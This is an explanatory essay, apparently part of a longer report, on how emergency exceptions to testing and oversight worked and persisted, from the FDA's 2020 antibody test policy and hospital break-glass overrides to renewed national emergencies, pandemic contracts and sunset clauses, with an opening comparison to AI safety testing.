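Vetting a supplier can show whether it is likely to deliver, but finding out whether its product works requires testing. In 2020, regulators and hospitals postponed or skipped some of that testing too. These cases resemble AI safety testing more closely than buying masks does.

### Emergency use authorisation

In the United States a company normally needs approval or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a medical test. Since 2004 the FDA has been able to grant an emergency use authorisation, a temporary permission to sell an unapproved product, once the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it. The secretary made that declaration for COVID-19 tests on 4 February 2020.

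The law sets four conditions for emergency use authorization, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. It must also be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. Full approval requires a higher standard, a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), a report by congressional auditors, states that a manufacturer's emergency submission is 100 to 200 pages long, compared with about 2,000 for full approval.

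Even so, the FDA reviews the evidence before the test goes on sale. The company must then collect data on how the test performs and report suspected false results, and the permission ends when the secretary's declaration does. These safeguards are fairly complete for an emergency exception, but in March 2020 the FDA made a further exception to them.

### The antibody test policy

Diagnostic tests detect the virus itself, while antibody (serology) tests detect the immune response that an infection leaves behind. An antibody test can therefore suggest that someone has had COVID-19 but cannot establish that they have it now.

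Diagnostic tests were in very short supply. The first one the FDA authorised, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was unusable in many laboratories for weeks. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories use their own diagnostic tests immediately, provided they had validated them, notified the agency and applied for authorisation within 15 business days. On 16 March it offered commercial manufacturers similar terms. That day it also let developers offer antibody tests without applying for authorisation, provided they validated the tests themselves, notified the FDA, and warned users that the agency had not reviewed the tests and that a result alone could not diagnose an infection.

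The FDA did this because it expected scientists to use antibody tests to study how far the virus had spread, and it meant to confine the tests to laboratories with the expertise to judge their quality. It also wanted to keep its reviewers available for diagnostic tests. Its microbiology staff normally handled about 100 test applications a year, but in spring 2020 they received more than 100 a month. Reviews took only three days on average in March, but they would very likely have taken longer if the FDA had also had to review every antibody test.

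Fierce Biotech reports that within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell antibody tests. By the end of April, 164 commercial tests were on the market, and by 4 May the FDA had individually authorised 12. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) describes sellers whose other products included scar lotion and "male enhancement powder". The FDA's website listed the tests that manufacturers had notified it about, which made them look official. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing that they would diagnose active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, meaning that the test would give a negative result to 97% of people who had never had the virus, but the actual specificity was close to 20%.

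On 4 May the FDA reversed the policy. It gave commercial manufacturers 10 business days to apply for authorisation and submit their validation data, according to the agency's own explanation, *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, by Shah and Shuren. It also set minimum standards, which West and colleagues report as 90% sensitivity (the share of previously infected people whom the test detects) and 95% specificity. This restored the review, but manufacturers that applied could keep selling their tests in the meantime.

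The government had also begun evaluating antibody tests at the National Cancer Institute, which assembled a panel of 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without, and ran manufacturers' kits on it. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the authorisation requests for tests the institute had evaluated lacked adequate performance data. That share may not hold for the whole market, since some kits went to the institute because the FDA wanted more data on them. By July 2021 the agency had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from its list. Some had serious faults, but others were removed because the manufacturer never applied for authorisation, so the total is not a count of inaccurate tests.

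### The officials' account

Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's medical devices centre, and Timothy Stenzel, its head of diagnostics, published their account in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2021. They call the March policy "flawed" in the long extracts that make up Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021). They write that other factors may have helped to flood the market, but "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen". They say that, knowing what they later learned, they would not have let companies sell antibody tests without FDA review and authorisation.

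According to MedTech Dive, they wrote that the safeguards failed because government officials had begun promoting antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy, and because insurance covered uses the science did not support. The FDA had judged the risk on the expectation that the tests would be used for research. The exception stayed in force after people began to want the tests as proof of immunity, even though that judgement no longer applied.

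Few commercial manufacturers used the exception for diagnostic tests, and one that did told the inspector general that insurers would not pay for its test until the FDA had authorised it. Money may therefore have discouraged companies from skipping the review for diagnostic tests while encouraging them to skip it for antibody tests.

The requirement to apply within 15 days did not keep out bad diagnostic tests. The FDA found design or validation problems in 82 of the 125 requests it analysed for laboratory-developed diagnostic tests. The exception for diagnostic tests is still much easier to defend than the one for antibody tests, which removed more scrutiny from a product that patients needed less urgently. Doctors needed diagnostic tests immediately and had almost nothing else, and trade associations told the GAO that the policy had been instrumental in expanding capacity.

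### What a positive result was worth

If 10,000 people take an antibody test that just meets the May 2020 standard, and 5% of them have had the virus, the test detects 90% of those 500 people, or 450. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 who have not had the virus, or 475. Only 450 of the 925 positive results, about 49%, are correct, so someone who tests positive is slightly more likely than not never to have had COVID-19.

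The manufacturer described its test honestly. The test is right for 95% of people who were never infected, but there are so many of them that false positives outnumber true positives. Shah and Shuren warned of this problem and suggested that some people might need two tests. If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, about 94% of people who test positive twice have had the virus. In a place where 20% of people have had the virus, about 82% of positive results from a single test are correct.

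Weak validation adds to the problem because small differences in specificity have large effects. At 5% prevalence, lowering specificity from 95% to 90% cuts the share of positive results that are correct from 49% to 32%. At a specificity of 20%, as in Laredo, the share falls to about 6%, so a positive result provides almost no information.

A small study cannot measure a test's specificity precisely. If a test wrongly flags four of 80 negative samples, its measured specificity is 95%, but the usual confidence interval runs from about 88% to nearly 99%. The share of positive results that are correct could then be anywhere from 28% to 77%. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* covers 61 authorised tests, and the confidence bounds on their specificity still run from 88% to 100%.

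Researchers can tolerate an inaccurate test better than patients can, provided they know how inaccurate it is. In the example, 9.25% of people test positive, and a statistician who knows the error rates can calculate the true figure of 5%. But if the specificity is really 90% and the statistician believes it is 95%, the same calculation gives about 10.6%, more than twice the true figure. So the FDA's original purpose, studying the spread of the virus, also depended on the validation it had left to the sellers.

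### Prediction models in hospitals

Meanwhile, researchers were publishing models to predict who had COVID-19 and which patients would become seriously ill. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed these models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*, and updated the review as more appeared. Their first update, covering studies up to 7 April 2020, assessed 66 models. The reviewers rated all of them at high or unclear risk of bias, meaning faults in the studies could have made the models look better than they were, and recommended none for use.

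Many studies compared COVID-19 patients with an unrepresentative group, or left out patients who had neither recovered nor died by the time the study ended. One model for predicting severe illness in children scored perfectly, but its developers tested it on the same 105 children whose data they had used to build it, only eight of whom were severely ill.

The final version, which Wynants and colleagues completed in July 2022, covered 731 new models or validations. Of the 606 that predicted who was at risk or how patients would fare, 545, or 90%, were at high risk of bias and 29 were at low risk. Hospitals therefore could not choose a model by its reported accuracy, since a badly designed study could easily produce the best score. A model at high risk of bias may still be useful, however, and many of these models probably never reached a ward. Katz and Sanchez, in *How COVID-19 revealed 3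 critical AI procurement blindspots*, wrote that medical facilities around the world were turning to AI to detect infections from voices or chest x-rays, with little guidance on how to judge whether it worked.

The Epic Deterioration Index differs because hospitals already had it. Epic sells electronic record systems, and its index estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to get worse. At least 100 US hospital systems have used it, according to *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*. Epic had developed the index on patients without COVID-19, and hospitals began using it for COVID-19 patients before anyone had validated it for that group.

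The later results were mixed. Researchers usually score such a model by how often it ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports a score of 0.80 for the index across 607 hospital stays with COVID-19, compared with 0.85 for a rival model developed by the study's researchers. The index's score fell to 0.74 for warnings at least 24 hours ahead, when doctors have the most time to act.

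The score of 0.80 is about the same as the index's score on patients in general. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports 0.79 from nearly 543,000 hospital stays. It also includes a 2021 study of COVID-19 patients in which 74% of those flagged at a high threshold deteriorated. But at that threshold the index caught only 39% of the patients who deteriorated, so a doctor reassured by a score below it would have missed most of them. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, studied 13,737 patients and found that the index performed acceptably when they judged each prediction separately but poorly when they judged each hospital stay as a whole. It also performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

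Hospitals that used the index early were therefore luckier than the buyers of antibody tests, since its accuracy roughly carried over to the new disease, though the right alarm threshold may not have. About 21% of COVID-19 stays involved a deterioration, compared with 4% of other stays. An alarm that caught half the patients who got worse and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest would be right about three times in five for COVID-19 patients, but only one time in five for other patients. A hospital could learn how far to trust the alarm only by checking it on its own new patients.

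### The vaccines, and what the FDA kept

The FDA also authorised the COVID-19 vaccines for emergency use, but it waived much less of its usual evidence and still required large randomised trials. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. In the main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group had developed COVID-19, compared with eight in the vaccine group. Outside advisers debated the data in public before the FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December 2020.

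The FDA asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose, instead of the at least six months it would expect for full approval. But most of the time saved came from companies overlapping the stages of their trials and governments paying for manufacturing before the results were in.

Authorisation also required manufacturers and vaccination providers to report serious adverse events. These reports mattered because a trial of this size cannot detect a very rare harm. In April 2021, US authorities paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of an unusual blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses.

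| Product | Kept before use | Shortened or dropped | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody tests, 16 March to 4 May 2020 | The developer's own validation, notice to the FDA, warnings to users | FDA review, and the duty to apply for it | None of the reporting duties that come with authorisation |
| Diagnostic tests sold or used on notice | The developer's own validation and notice to the FDA | FDA review, postponed until after use began | An application within 15 business days, with reporting duties only once authorised |
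| Epic index for COVID-19 patients | Validation on other patients | Validation on COVID-19 patients | Studies that researchers chose to do |
| Vaccines | Large randomised trials, FDA review, public debate by advisers | Length of follow-up | Mandatory reports of serious adverse events |

Vaccines arguably called for more caution, since hundreds of millions of healthy people would take them, but antibody tests also needed far less work to check. The cancer institute's panel had only 110 blood samples. Once it existed, the FDA could have required every manufacturer's test to pass it before being sold. This was not possible on 16 March, when there was no panel and samples from infected patients were scarce. Shuren and Stenzel therefore recommend setting up the capacity for independent evaluation before the next outbreak.

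In the UK, scientists at Oxford University tested antibody kits after the government had bought them and found millions unusable. It was too late to save the money, but the check prevented the public from getting wrong results.

### What US regulators have changed

The GAO criticised the FDA in 2022 for having no policy on when to begin or end such exceptions. On 30 September 2021 the FDA had authorised 412 COVID-19 tests but was still allowing 370 others that it had not reviewed. Officials told the GAO that the risks of allowing unreviewed tests had begun to outweigh the benefits as their number grew, but the FDA did not start phasing out the practice until that November.

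The FDA responded with final guidance, *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests*, dated 23 September 2025. The agency says it will weigh the public need, the benefits and risks, the supply of authorised alternatives, and any safeguards against false results. Each future exception should state its scope, reasons and duration, and the performance expected of the tests. The FDA also intends to reconsider the balance periodically and end the exception when, for example, authorised tests can meet the need.

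This would have helped in 2020, when the antibody policy had neither performance thresholds nor an end date. But the guidance is not binding, sets no maximum duration and lets the FDA extend the period it first announces. It also does not adopt Shuren and Stenzel's main conclusion, that no antibody test should go on sale without authorisation. It treats a prompt application and independent government evaluation as safeguards the FDA may consider, but requires neither.

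Other preparations are incomplete. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft on how developers should validate tests for new diseases, *Validation of Certain In Vitro Diagnostic Devices for Emerging Pathogens* (2025). In June the GAO concluded in *Public Health Preparedness* (2025) that the health department still needed a coordinated national approach to pandemic testing.

The FDA is also in a weaker position to regulate tests that laboratories develop for their own use, which made up 285 of the 370 tests it was tolerating in 2021. Abram (2025), in *FDA's Latest On Emergency Diagnostics And A No-Frills Rescission*, notes that the agency withdrew its rule on regulating them in September 2025, after a federal court struck it down that spring. This may make it harder for the FDA to demand a review of such tests in the next emergency. The September guidance applies only to diagnostic tests,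 so it does not cover validating an existing prediction model before a hospital uses it on patients with a new disease.

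## How exceptions become routine and then permanent

People may use an emergency exception so often that it becomes the normal way to work, or it may stay in force after the emergency is over. These problems need different safeguards, because an end date does little to stop staff from overriding a check hundreds of times a day, and careful logging does nothing to end a power that nobody repeals.

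The best evidence on how often people use emergency exceptions comes from hospital logs of "break-glass" access, in which clinicians override the normal restrictions on patient records. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that clinicians need a way around strict access rules because care is unpredictable and hard to fit into them. When in doubt, a hospital has to allow access, unlike railway signals and nuclear plants, which are designed to refuse it.

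### Overrides in Norwegian hospitals

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a hospital record system. They found that so many staff overrode the system's access controls, and did so so often, that the overrides could not count as exceptions. The log was also so large, and the stated reasons so uninformative, that auditing it for misuse was not feasible.

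Hystad's (2014) master's thesis on access to patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, reports figures from Rostad's thesis for eight hospitals in central Norway over one month. Staff used a general override 54,096 times, or for 17% of all the records they opened, and a separate emergency override 67 times. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves, opening roughly half of 100,000 patients' records this way.

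Staff pick a reason from a list to use the general override, but to use the emergency one they typically have to write a reason and re-enter their password, and they get access for a limited time. Under Norway's code of practice, hospitals should also follow up every emergency use as a deviation from the rules.

The emergency override stayed rare enough to review. At five minutes per case, one reviewer could check all 67 emergency uses in less than a day, while the general overrides would take about 4,500 hours, or a month's full-time work for nearly 30 people.

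Hystad extracted logs from Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway for August and September 2013. Staff overrode the access rules 33,577 times, and only 180 of those were emergencies. The most common reason, used 10,031 times, was internal control and quality assurance. Other reasons were enquiries from a patient's clinician, finishing paperwork, and requests for documents from insurers and public bodies.

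The hospital's 588 secretaries averaged about 20 overrides each and made roughly a third of the total, while its 452 senior doctors averaged fewer than eight. Most of the overrides were probably for legitimate work that the access rules had failed to allow for.

These figures are snapshots, so they establish that overriding was routine but not that it was increasing. Australia has figures for several years.

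### Emergency access in Australia

My Health Record is Australia's national summary of each patient's health information. Patients can lock their records with a code, and a health provider can override the lock if there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. The Australian National Audit Office reported in 2019 that monthly use of this emergency function had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. Providers used it 6,557 times in 2022, or about 546 times a month, according to *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, a 2024 assessment by the privacy regulator, OAIC.

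The system's expansion explains some of that growth. It was opt-in until early 2019, when it expanded to cover nine in ten Australians. Emergency uses were still only about 0.1% of all accesses that year. It is more worrying that only 8.2% of the emergency uses involved a record that the patient had restricted. The others had no restriction to override, which suggests that many staff did not know what the function was for.

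The agency running the system asked for a written explanation of every use, which was much stricter than the Norwegian practice. Some providers never replied, and some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law. ANAO found that the agency had not reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator. The agency had no procedure for assessing the explanations it received.

The regulator surveyed 300 general practices and pharmacies that, according to the central log, had used the function in 2022. Of those that answered the question, 65% said they had not used it. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 that had a policy on recording emergency access, almost half said they kept no records of it. The sample deliberately included heavy users, so the results may not apply to the average clinic, although heavy users most need to know what their staff are doing.

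Sixty-five respondents gave the patient's consent as a reason for using the function. A patient who can consent can usually supply the code, so this is hardly an emergency. The OAIC also had to remind clinics not to use the function when a patient had forgotten the code. Australian providers had one override for every kind of difficulty, whereas Norwegian staff had one for everyday problems and another for emergencies. That may be why Norwegian staff continued to reserve the emergency override for emergencies, though the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

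### Why overriding becomes normal

Exceptions become routine partly because the normal process allows too little. When Hystad asked staff to rank the problems with access control, they put two at the top: the system did not open enough records automatically, and the list of reasons for an override often left out the real one. A secretary then uses an override for ordinary work such as answering a letter.

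Hospitals can also widen ordinary access so that staff record fewer exceptions, but this removes the check for everybody. In 2012, Sørlandet switched to a system that opens a record automatically when there is a recorded decision about the patient's care. A simulation study, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, had suggested that such a change would probably reduce the burden of overrides. A year after the switch, staff were still using more than 16,000 overrides a month. The hospital had also given staff wider ordinary access than it first intended, partly because they found overriding cumbersome.

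The other cause is too little review. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) gives the example of the University of Michigan Health System, where one record system logged more than four million accesses in a week. Reviewers there and elsewhere mostly looked at the logs after a complaint or when the patient was famous. They were therefore unlikely to check who had opened an ordinary patient's record unless the patient asked.

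Software can narrow the search. In a Norwegian pilot that Hystad describes, a program scored 7.3 million record accesses for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them especially high scores, and the hospital passed 29 to managers for follow-up. In surveys of Norwegian health workers, between 14% and 18% admitted reading a record without a professional reason at least once. The surveys covered a longer period than the pilot, so the figures are not directly comparable, but it is hard to believe that the program caught most of the snooping.

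More monitoring would also carry risk. In one survey, about 5% of respondents said they had avoided reading something they should have read because the system would log it.

Henry (2025) notes in *Myth or fact?* that some American organisations require staff to break the glass for every patient, although the function is useful mainly for protecting people whose colleagues might be curious about them. This requirement makes overriding routine, and staff soon learn to click through a warning that appears every time.

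The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Engineers examined the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then came back safely, which made the next damage easier to accept. In 1985 a manager restricted launches because of the seals, then waived the restriction flight after flight. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people gradually come to treat a departure from the standard as normal because nothing bad has followed from it yet.

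Her account is unsettling because the engineers mostly followed the rules. They filled in the forms and held the reviews, and the waiver procedure itself helped make the danger seem ordinary, which was harder to correct than cheating would have been.

Norwegian hospitals show signs of the same habit. Hystad cites a project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where a third of the most frequent overriders did not consciously choose a reason. Of 17 heavy users interviewed, about half found overriding irritating and the other half said you get used to it. The comparison has limits, since most of these overrides were harmless and the seals were not. But once people pick reasons at random, a reviewer can no longer tell a harmless override from a harmful one.

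### Renewal without fresh proof

An exception can also last too long even if people rarely use it. In the simplest case, the person who holds the power keeps renewing it.

On 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency and froze Iranian government assets. Iran released the last hostages on 20 January 1981. Every president since has renewed the emergency, which passed its 45th anniversary in 2024.

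The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to keep emergencies from becoming permanent. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, but the president does not have to produce new evidence or persuade anyone. In the notices on Iran, presidents have for years given much the same two reasons, that relations are not yet normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages.

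The second reason has merit, because a tribunal in The Hague has been settling claims under those agreements since 1981, and ending the emergency carelessly could disrupt its work. But that is a reason to pass an ordinary law on the tribunal, which Congress has had four decades to do. Most current sanctions on Iran rest on a separate emergency that President Bill Clinton declared in 1995.

Congress was meant to act as a safeguard under the National Emergencies Act, which requires both Houses to consider every six months whether an emergency should end. Neither House voted on ending one until 2019. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling forced it to change the procedure, and the president can now veto the decision. When both Houses voted in 2019 to end President Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, he vetoed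 it, and Congress fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. By 2025 more than 40 national emergencies were in force.

### A temporary supplier becomes infrastructure

In March 2020 the English health service needed to know quickly how many beds, ventilators and staff each hospital had. It set up a COVID-19 data store and brought in several technology companies, including Palantir, an American firm known for its work for intelligence agencies. Palantir charged £1 for the first few months. Officials said they would destroy or return the data when the emergency ended.

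In December 2020 the government gave Palantir a two-year contract worth about £23 million without an open competition. The website openDemocracy sued over the contract, and in 2021 the government agreed to consult the public before extending Palantir's role beyond the pandemic. By then hospitals had started trying the software on other problems, such as waiting lists.

The health service did hold a competition for the permanent version, the Federated Data Platform, which connects data across hospitals. In November 2023 a group led by Palantir won the contract, which was worth up to £330 million and could run for up to seven years. Five months earlier, the health service had paid Palantir about £25 million, again without competition, to move existing work from the pandemic system to whatever system replaced it. By 2025 dozens of hospital trusts were using the new platform.

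The exception legally ended when the competition began. But by then Palantir had three years' experience of the health service's data, and staff across the service already knew its software. It may also have had the best product. Nobody can now tell which of these explains why it won, because no rival had the same chance to learn. A price of £1 was a reason for caution in 2020, since a company that charges almost nothing for emergency work presumably expects to benefit later.

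The first contract had an end date, but it did not help much. By the time the contract expired, officials depended on the service and had no alternative ready. They could have avoided this only by starting on a replacement, or at least on a plan for moving the data elsewhere, while the emergency contract was still running.

### A temporary threshold becomes ordinary law

Before the pandemic, an Italian public body could award a contract without seeking other quotes only if it was worth less than €40,000. In July 2020 the government raised the limit by decree, and when Parliament converted the decree into law that September, it set the limit at €150,000 for building works and €75,000 for goods and services. The higher limits were to last until the end of 2021. The stated purpose was to encourage public investment and soften the economic damage from COVID-19, so the emergency measure was aimed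 at the economy rather than hospitals.

In May 2021 another decree raised the limit for goods and services to €139,000 and extended the scheme to 30 June 2023. The temporary limits expired on that date, and Italy's new procurement code began to apply to purchases the next day. The code set nearly the same limits, €150,000 for works and €140,000 for goods and services, with no end date.

This may be a reasonable policy. On a small contract, a competition can cost more than it saves. The new ceiling for goods and services is also roughly the value at which EU law starts to require central government to hold a competition. A government that has tried a simpler rule for three years is entitled to keep it, provided it reviews the results.

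ANAC, Italy's anti-corruption authority, reported in 2025 that the number of contracts worth between €135,000 and €140,000 had more than tripled since 2021. Some bunching is expected just below a new limit, but it can also mean that buyers are splitting or trimming contracts to avoid competition. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

Italy's case differs from the American one because a legislature did make a fresh decision. But by 2023 the decision was whether to take away a freedom that thousands of buyers had used for three years, which is politically much harder than declining to grant it in the first place.

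### A trial is extended

A French law of 19 May 2023 allowed the police and transport operators to use algorithmic video surveillance on a trial basis at large events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software scans camera footage for eight kinds of incident, such as an abandoned bag, a fire or a crowd that is too dense, and alerts an operator. The law banned facial recognition and set the trial to end on 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

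The law also required an independent evaluation. The evaluation committee found that the software performed unevenly and was poor at spotting abandoned objects. But the prime minister, Michel Barnier, had said in October 2024, months before the committee published its findings, that he wanted to extend the method.

Parliament voted in March 2025 to extend the trial to the end of 2027 through an amendment to a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck down the amendment on 24 April because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then put the same extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, and the Senate approved that bill in June 2025.

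The French trial had almost all the safeguards that the American emergencies lack, including a narrow scope, a fixed end date and an outside evaluation. The end date forced the government to return to Parliament for an extension, and a court blocked the first attempt. But the evaluation had little apparent effect on what the government wanted. The law set no minimum performance standard for continuing the trial, so a mediocre result could justify more testing as easily as stopping.

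### Exceptions that ended

Many exceptions end, but they get less attention than those that last. The High Priority Lane for protective equipment closed in May 2020, about two months after it opened. No law or court required it to close. Buyers had already ordered so much equipment that they had little further need for the lane.

The lane also had few people with a reason to keep it going. Some of its staff were on loan from elsewhere. The UK Anti-Corruption Coalition's *Closing Written Statement on Module 5, Government Procurement* (2025) quotes one of them, a caseworker from the education department, who complained of "jumping through hoops" for suppliers with connections. Someone like that is unlikely to campaign to make the lane permanent. A standing body whose job is to grant waivers, such as the board the US military has for AI, is harder to close because it still has work when a crisis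 passes.

The Coronavirus Act 2020, a more deliberate case, gave British ministers temporary powers over matters from court hearings to the detention of people who might be infectious. Most of these powers were to expire after two years. Ministers had to report every two months, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep the powers.

The six-monthly votes had very little effect, since MPs had to accept or reject the temporary powers as a whole and accepted them each time. The two-year limit had more effect. Ministers ended several powers early, and the rest lapsed in March 2022, except for a few that ministers extended for up to six months. Some of the powers had been of little use. Prosecutors reviewed the charges brought under the powers over potentially infectious people and found that all of those charges were wrong.

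Parliament did make one of this Act's temporary measures, the wider use of video links in court, permanent through a separate law in 2022. It debated the change on its merits after two years' experience, which is a sensible way to make a temporary measure permanent. Most of the lockdown rules, however, were made under a 1984 public health law that is still in force.

Congress passed a resolution ending the US COVID-19 national emergency, and President Joe Biden signed it on 10 April 2023, a month before he had planned to end the emergency.

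These exceptions lasted when they were convenient to someone who could keep them in place, such as a president with a sanctions policy or a hospital with a working data system. They ended when people had stopped using them, or when they were so unpopular that politicians wanted credit for ending them. End dates mattered mainly when letting the exception lapse was also the easiest option. This pattern comes from a handful of well-known cases, so it is only a plausible rule of thumb.

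### Do emergency powers ratchet upward?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs made the classic argument that emergency exceptions become permanent. He studied the United States through two world wars and the Depression and found that government expands in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. The next crisis starts from that higher level. He compared this to a ratchet, a wheel that turns in only one direction.

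Higgs was interested in the government's authority as well as its spending. He thought crises change what people regard as normal and leave behind laws, agencies and court rulings that officials can use again. For instance, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to deal with wartime commerce. In March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country, although the United States was at peace.

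The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule disputed the view that emergency restrictions become permanent in their article *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), which they developed into the book *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They wrote mainly about civil liberties and pointed out that these had grown in the United States during a century of wars. If every emergency had permanently reduced freedom, Americans should have had very little left by 2001. Governments relaxed wartime censorship and detention when the wars ended, and later shame over the internment of Japanese Americans made a repeat less likely.

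They also asked what would stop emergency measures from being reversed. A court can limit an emergency ruling to its facts, and a legislature can repeal an emergency law. Voters who keep a measure after the crisis may have found that they like it. On this view, the survival of Italy's higher limits is no more suspicious than that of any other reform.

Posner and Vermeule are right that persistence alone proves nothing, but their argument is weaker for exceptions the public never sees. Voters noticed lockdowns and could demand an end to them, but probably few had an opinion on the Iranian emergency or on direct awards below €140,000. Measures also stay in place without any effort unless people with other priorities work to repeal them. This is the kind of mechanism Posner and Vermeule asked for, though it works only where exceptions continue by default.

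Examples can't easily settle the dispute because each side has plenty, and exceptions that ended are easier to forget than those that survive. A fair test would be to list every exception a government made in one crisis and follow them all for ten or twenty years. Testing Higgs's broader claim would also require estimating how much government would have grown without the crisis, since welfare states expanded even in countries and decades without one.

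### How well sunset clauses work

If the default matters, a sunset clause ought to help by reversing it. The record of four well-known emergency laws is mixed.

| Law | Time limit | What the legislature did |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, UK | Six months unless renewed | Renewed or re-enacted it for about 25 years, then replaced it with a permanent law in 2000 |
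| USA PATRIOT Act 2001 | 16 surveillance powers to lapse at the end of 2005 | Extended them briefly, made 14 permanent in 2006, and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in March 2020 |
| Anti-terrorism Act 2001, Canada | Two investigative powers to lapse after five years | Let both lapse in 2007 and restored them in 2013 |
| Coronavirus Act 2020, UK | Most temporary powers to lapse after two years | Let nearly all lapse in 2022 |

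Three of the four concern terrorism, where the threat has no obvious end and politicians fear having voted against a power shortly before an attack. A pandemic, by contrast, visibly subsides. Sunset clauses may therefore work better for emergencies that would visibly end anyway than for open-ended ones, where they are needed most.

What legislators know when they vote on a renewal also matters. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues that a temporary law lets legislators decide twice, the second time with more information. Congress renewed the PATRIOT Act's remaining temporary powers several times with few changes. Then in 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using one of them to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. When that power next came up for renewal in June 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.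 The deadline gave legislators an opportunity to act, but they needed the leak to learn how the power was being used.

Routine reviews can also wear out the reviewers. Starting in 1976, about 36 American states passed sunset laws that closed ordinary government agencies unless the legislature renewed them. Several states later repealed or suspended these laws, largely because the reviews took a lot of time and led to few closures. The American emergencies had the opposite problem. Renewing them took too little work, since the president can renew one with a single page.

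A sunset clause can make a bad exception easier to pass. The British Parliament approved the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 within about a week of the Birmingham pub bombings. The Act allowed suspects to be held for up to seven days without charge, and the home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called its powers draconian. The promise that they were temporary helped make them acceptable, but a version of the detention power is still in permanent law.

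## What publication, audits, courts and recovery achieved after the crisis

An end date stops people from using an exception again, but it doesn't affect contracts they have already signed. Any problems in those contracts have to be found by later review, and reviewers can only work from what buyers recorded and published. During the pandemic, buyers still had to publish a notice within 30 days of each award, and the Cabinet Office reminded them of this in March 2020. Hallett found that health buyers in all four nations broke this rule.

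| Buyer | Direct awards for PPE | Notices published late |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Social Care, England | 535 | 504 (94%) |
| NHS National Services Scotland | 74 | 59 (80%) |
| NHS Wales Shared Services Partnership | 35, of which auditors sampled 16 | 9 of the 16 (56%) |
| Business Services Organisation, Northern Ireland | 48 | 7 (15%) |

The English total covers awards up to 7 October 2020. It is larger than the roughly 400 PPE contracts Hallett counts elsewhere, so it may include other pandemic purchases. Some notices were about two years late. The UK Anti-Corruption Coalition analysed a group published in June 2022 for contracts worth £4.8 billion from April and May 2020.

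### Why the notices were late

Officials compiled the notices by hand, searching emails and shared mailboxes in several departments. The Cabinet Office worried that a mistake in a notice could lead to criticism or a lawsuit, so departments checked each one manually, which delayed publication further. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told the inquiry that the approach was to "deal with any legal headaches later" because saving lives came first.

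Workload is a fair excuse for late notices in April 2020 but a poor one for those in the autumn. Even if each notice had taken one official a whole day, ten officials, or 2% of the buying operation's staff at its height, could have finished all 535 in about 11 weeks. The number of contracts does not explain the pattern, since Scotland had far fewer than England and was late with most of its notices, while Northern Ireland published most of its notices on time.

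The duty to publish also had gaps. Buyers in the devolved nations did not have to publish a notice if the supplier's country was in neither the EU nor the World Trade Organization's purchasing agreement, so contracts with Chinese companies were exempt. The published information on Wales's most valuable PPE contract named the Welsh company that brokered the deal instead of the Chinese supplier. Scottish buyers did not have to publish contract values until December 2024.

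### The 2021 ruling and the first audits

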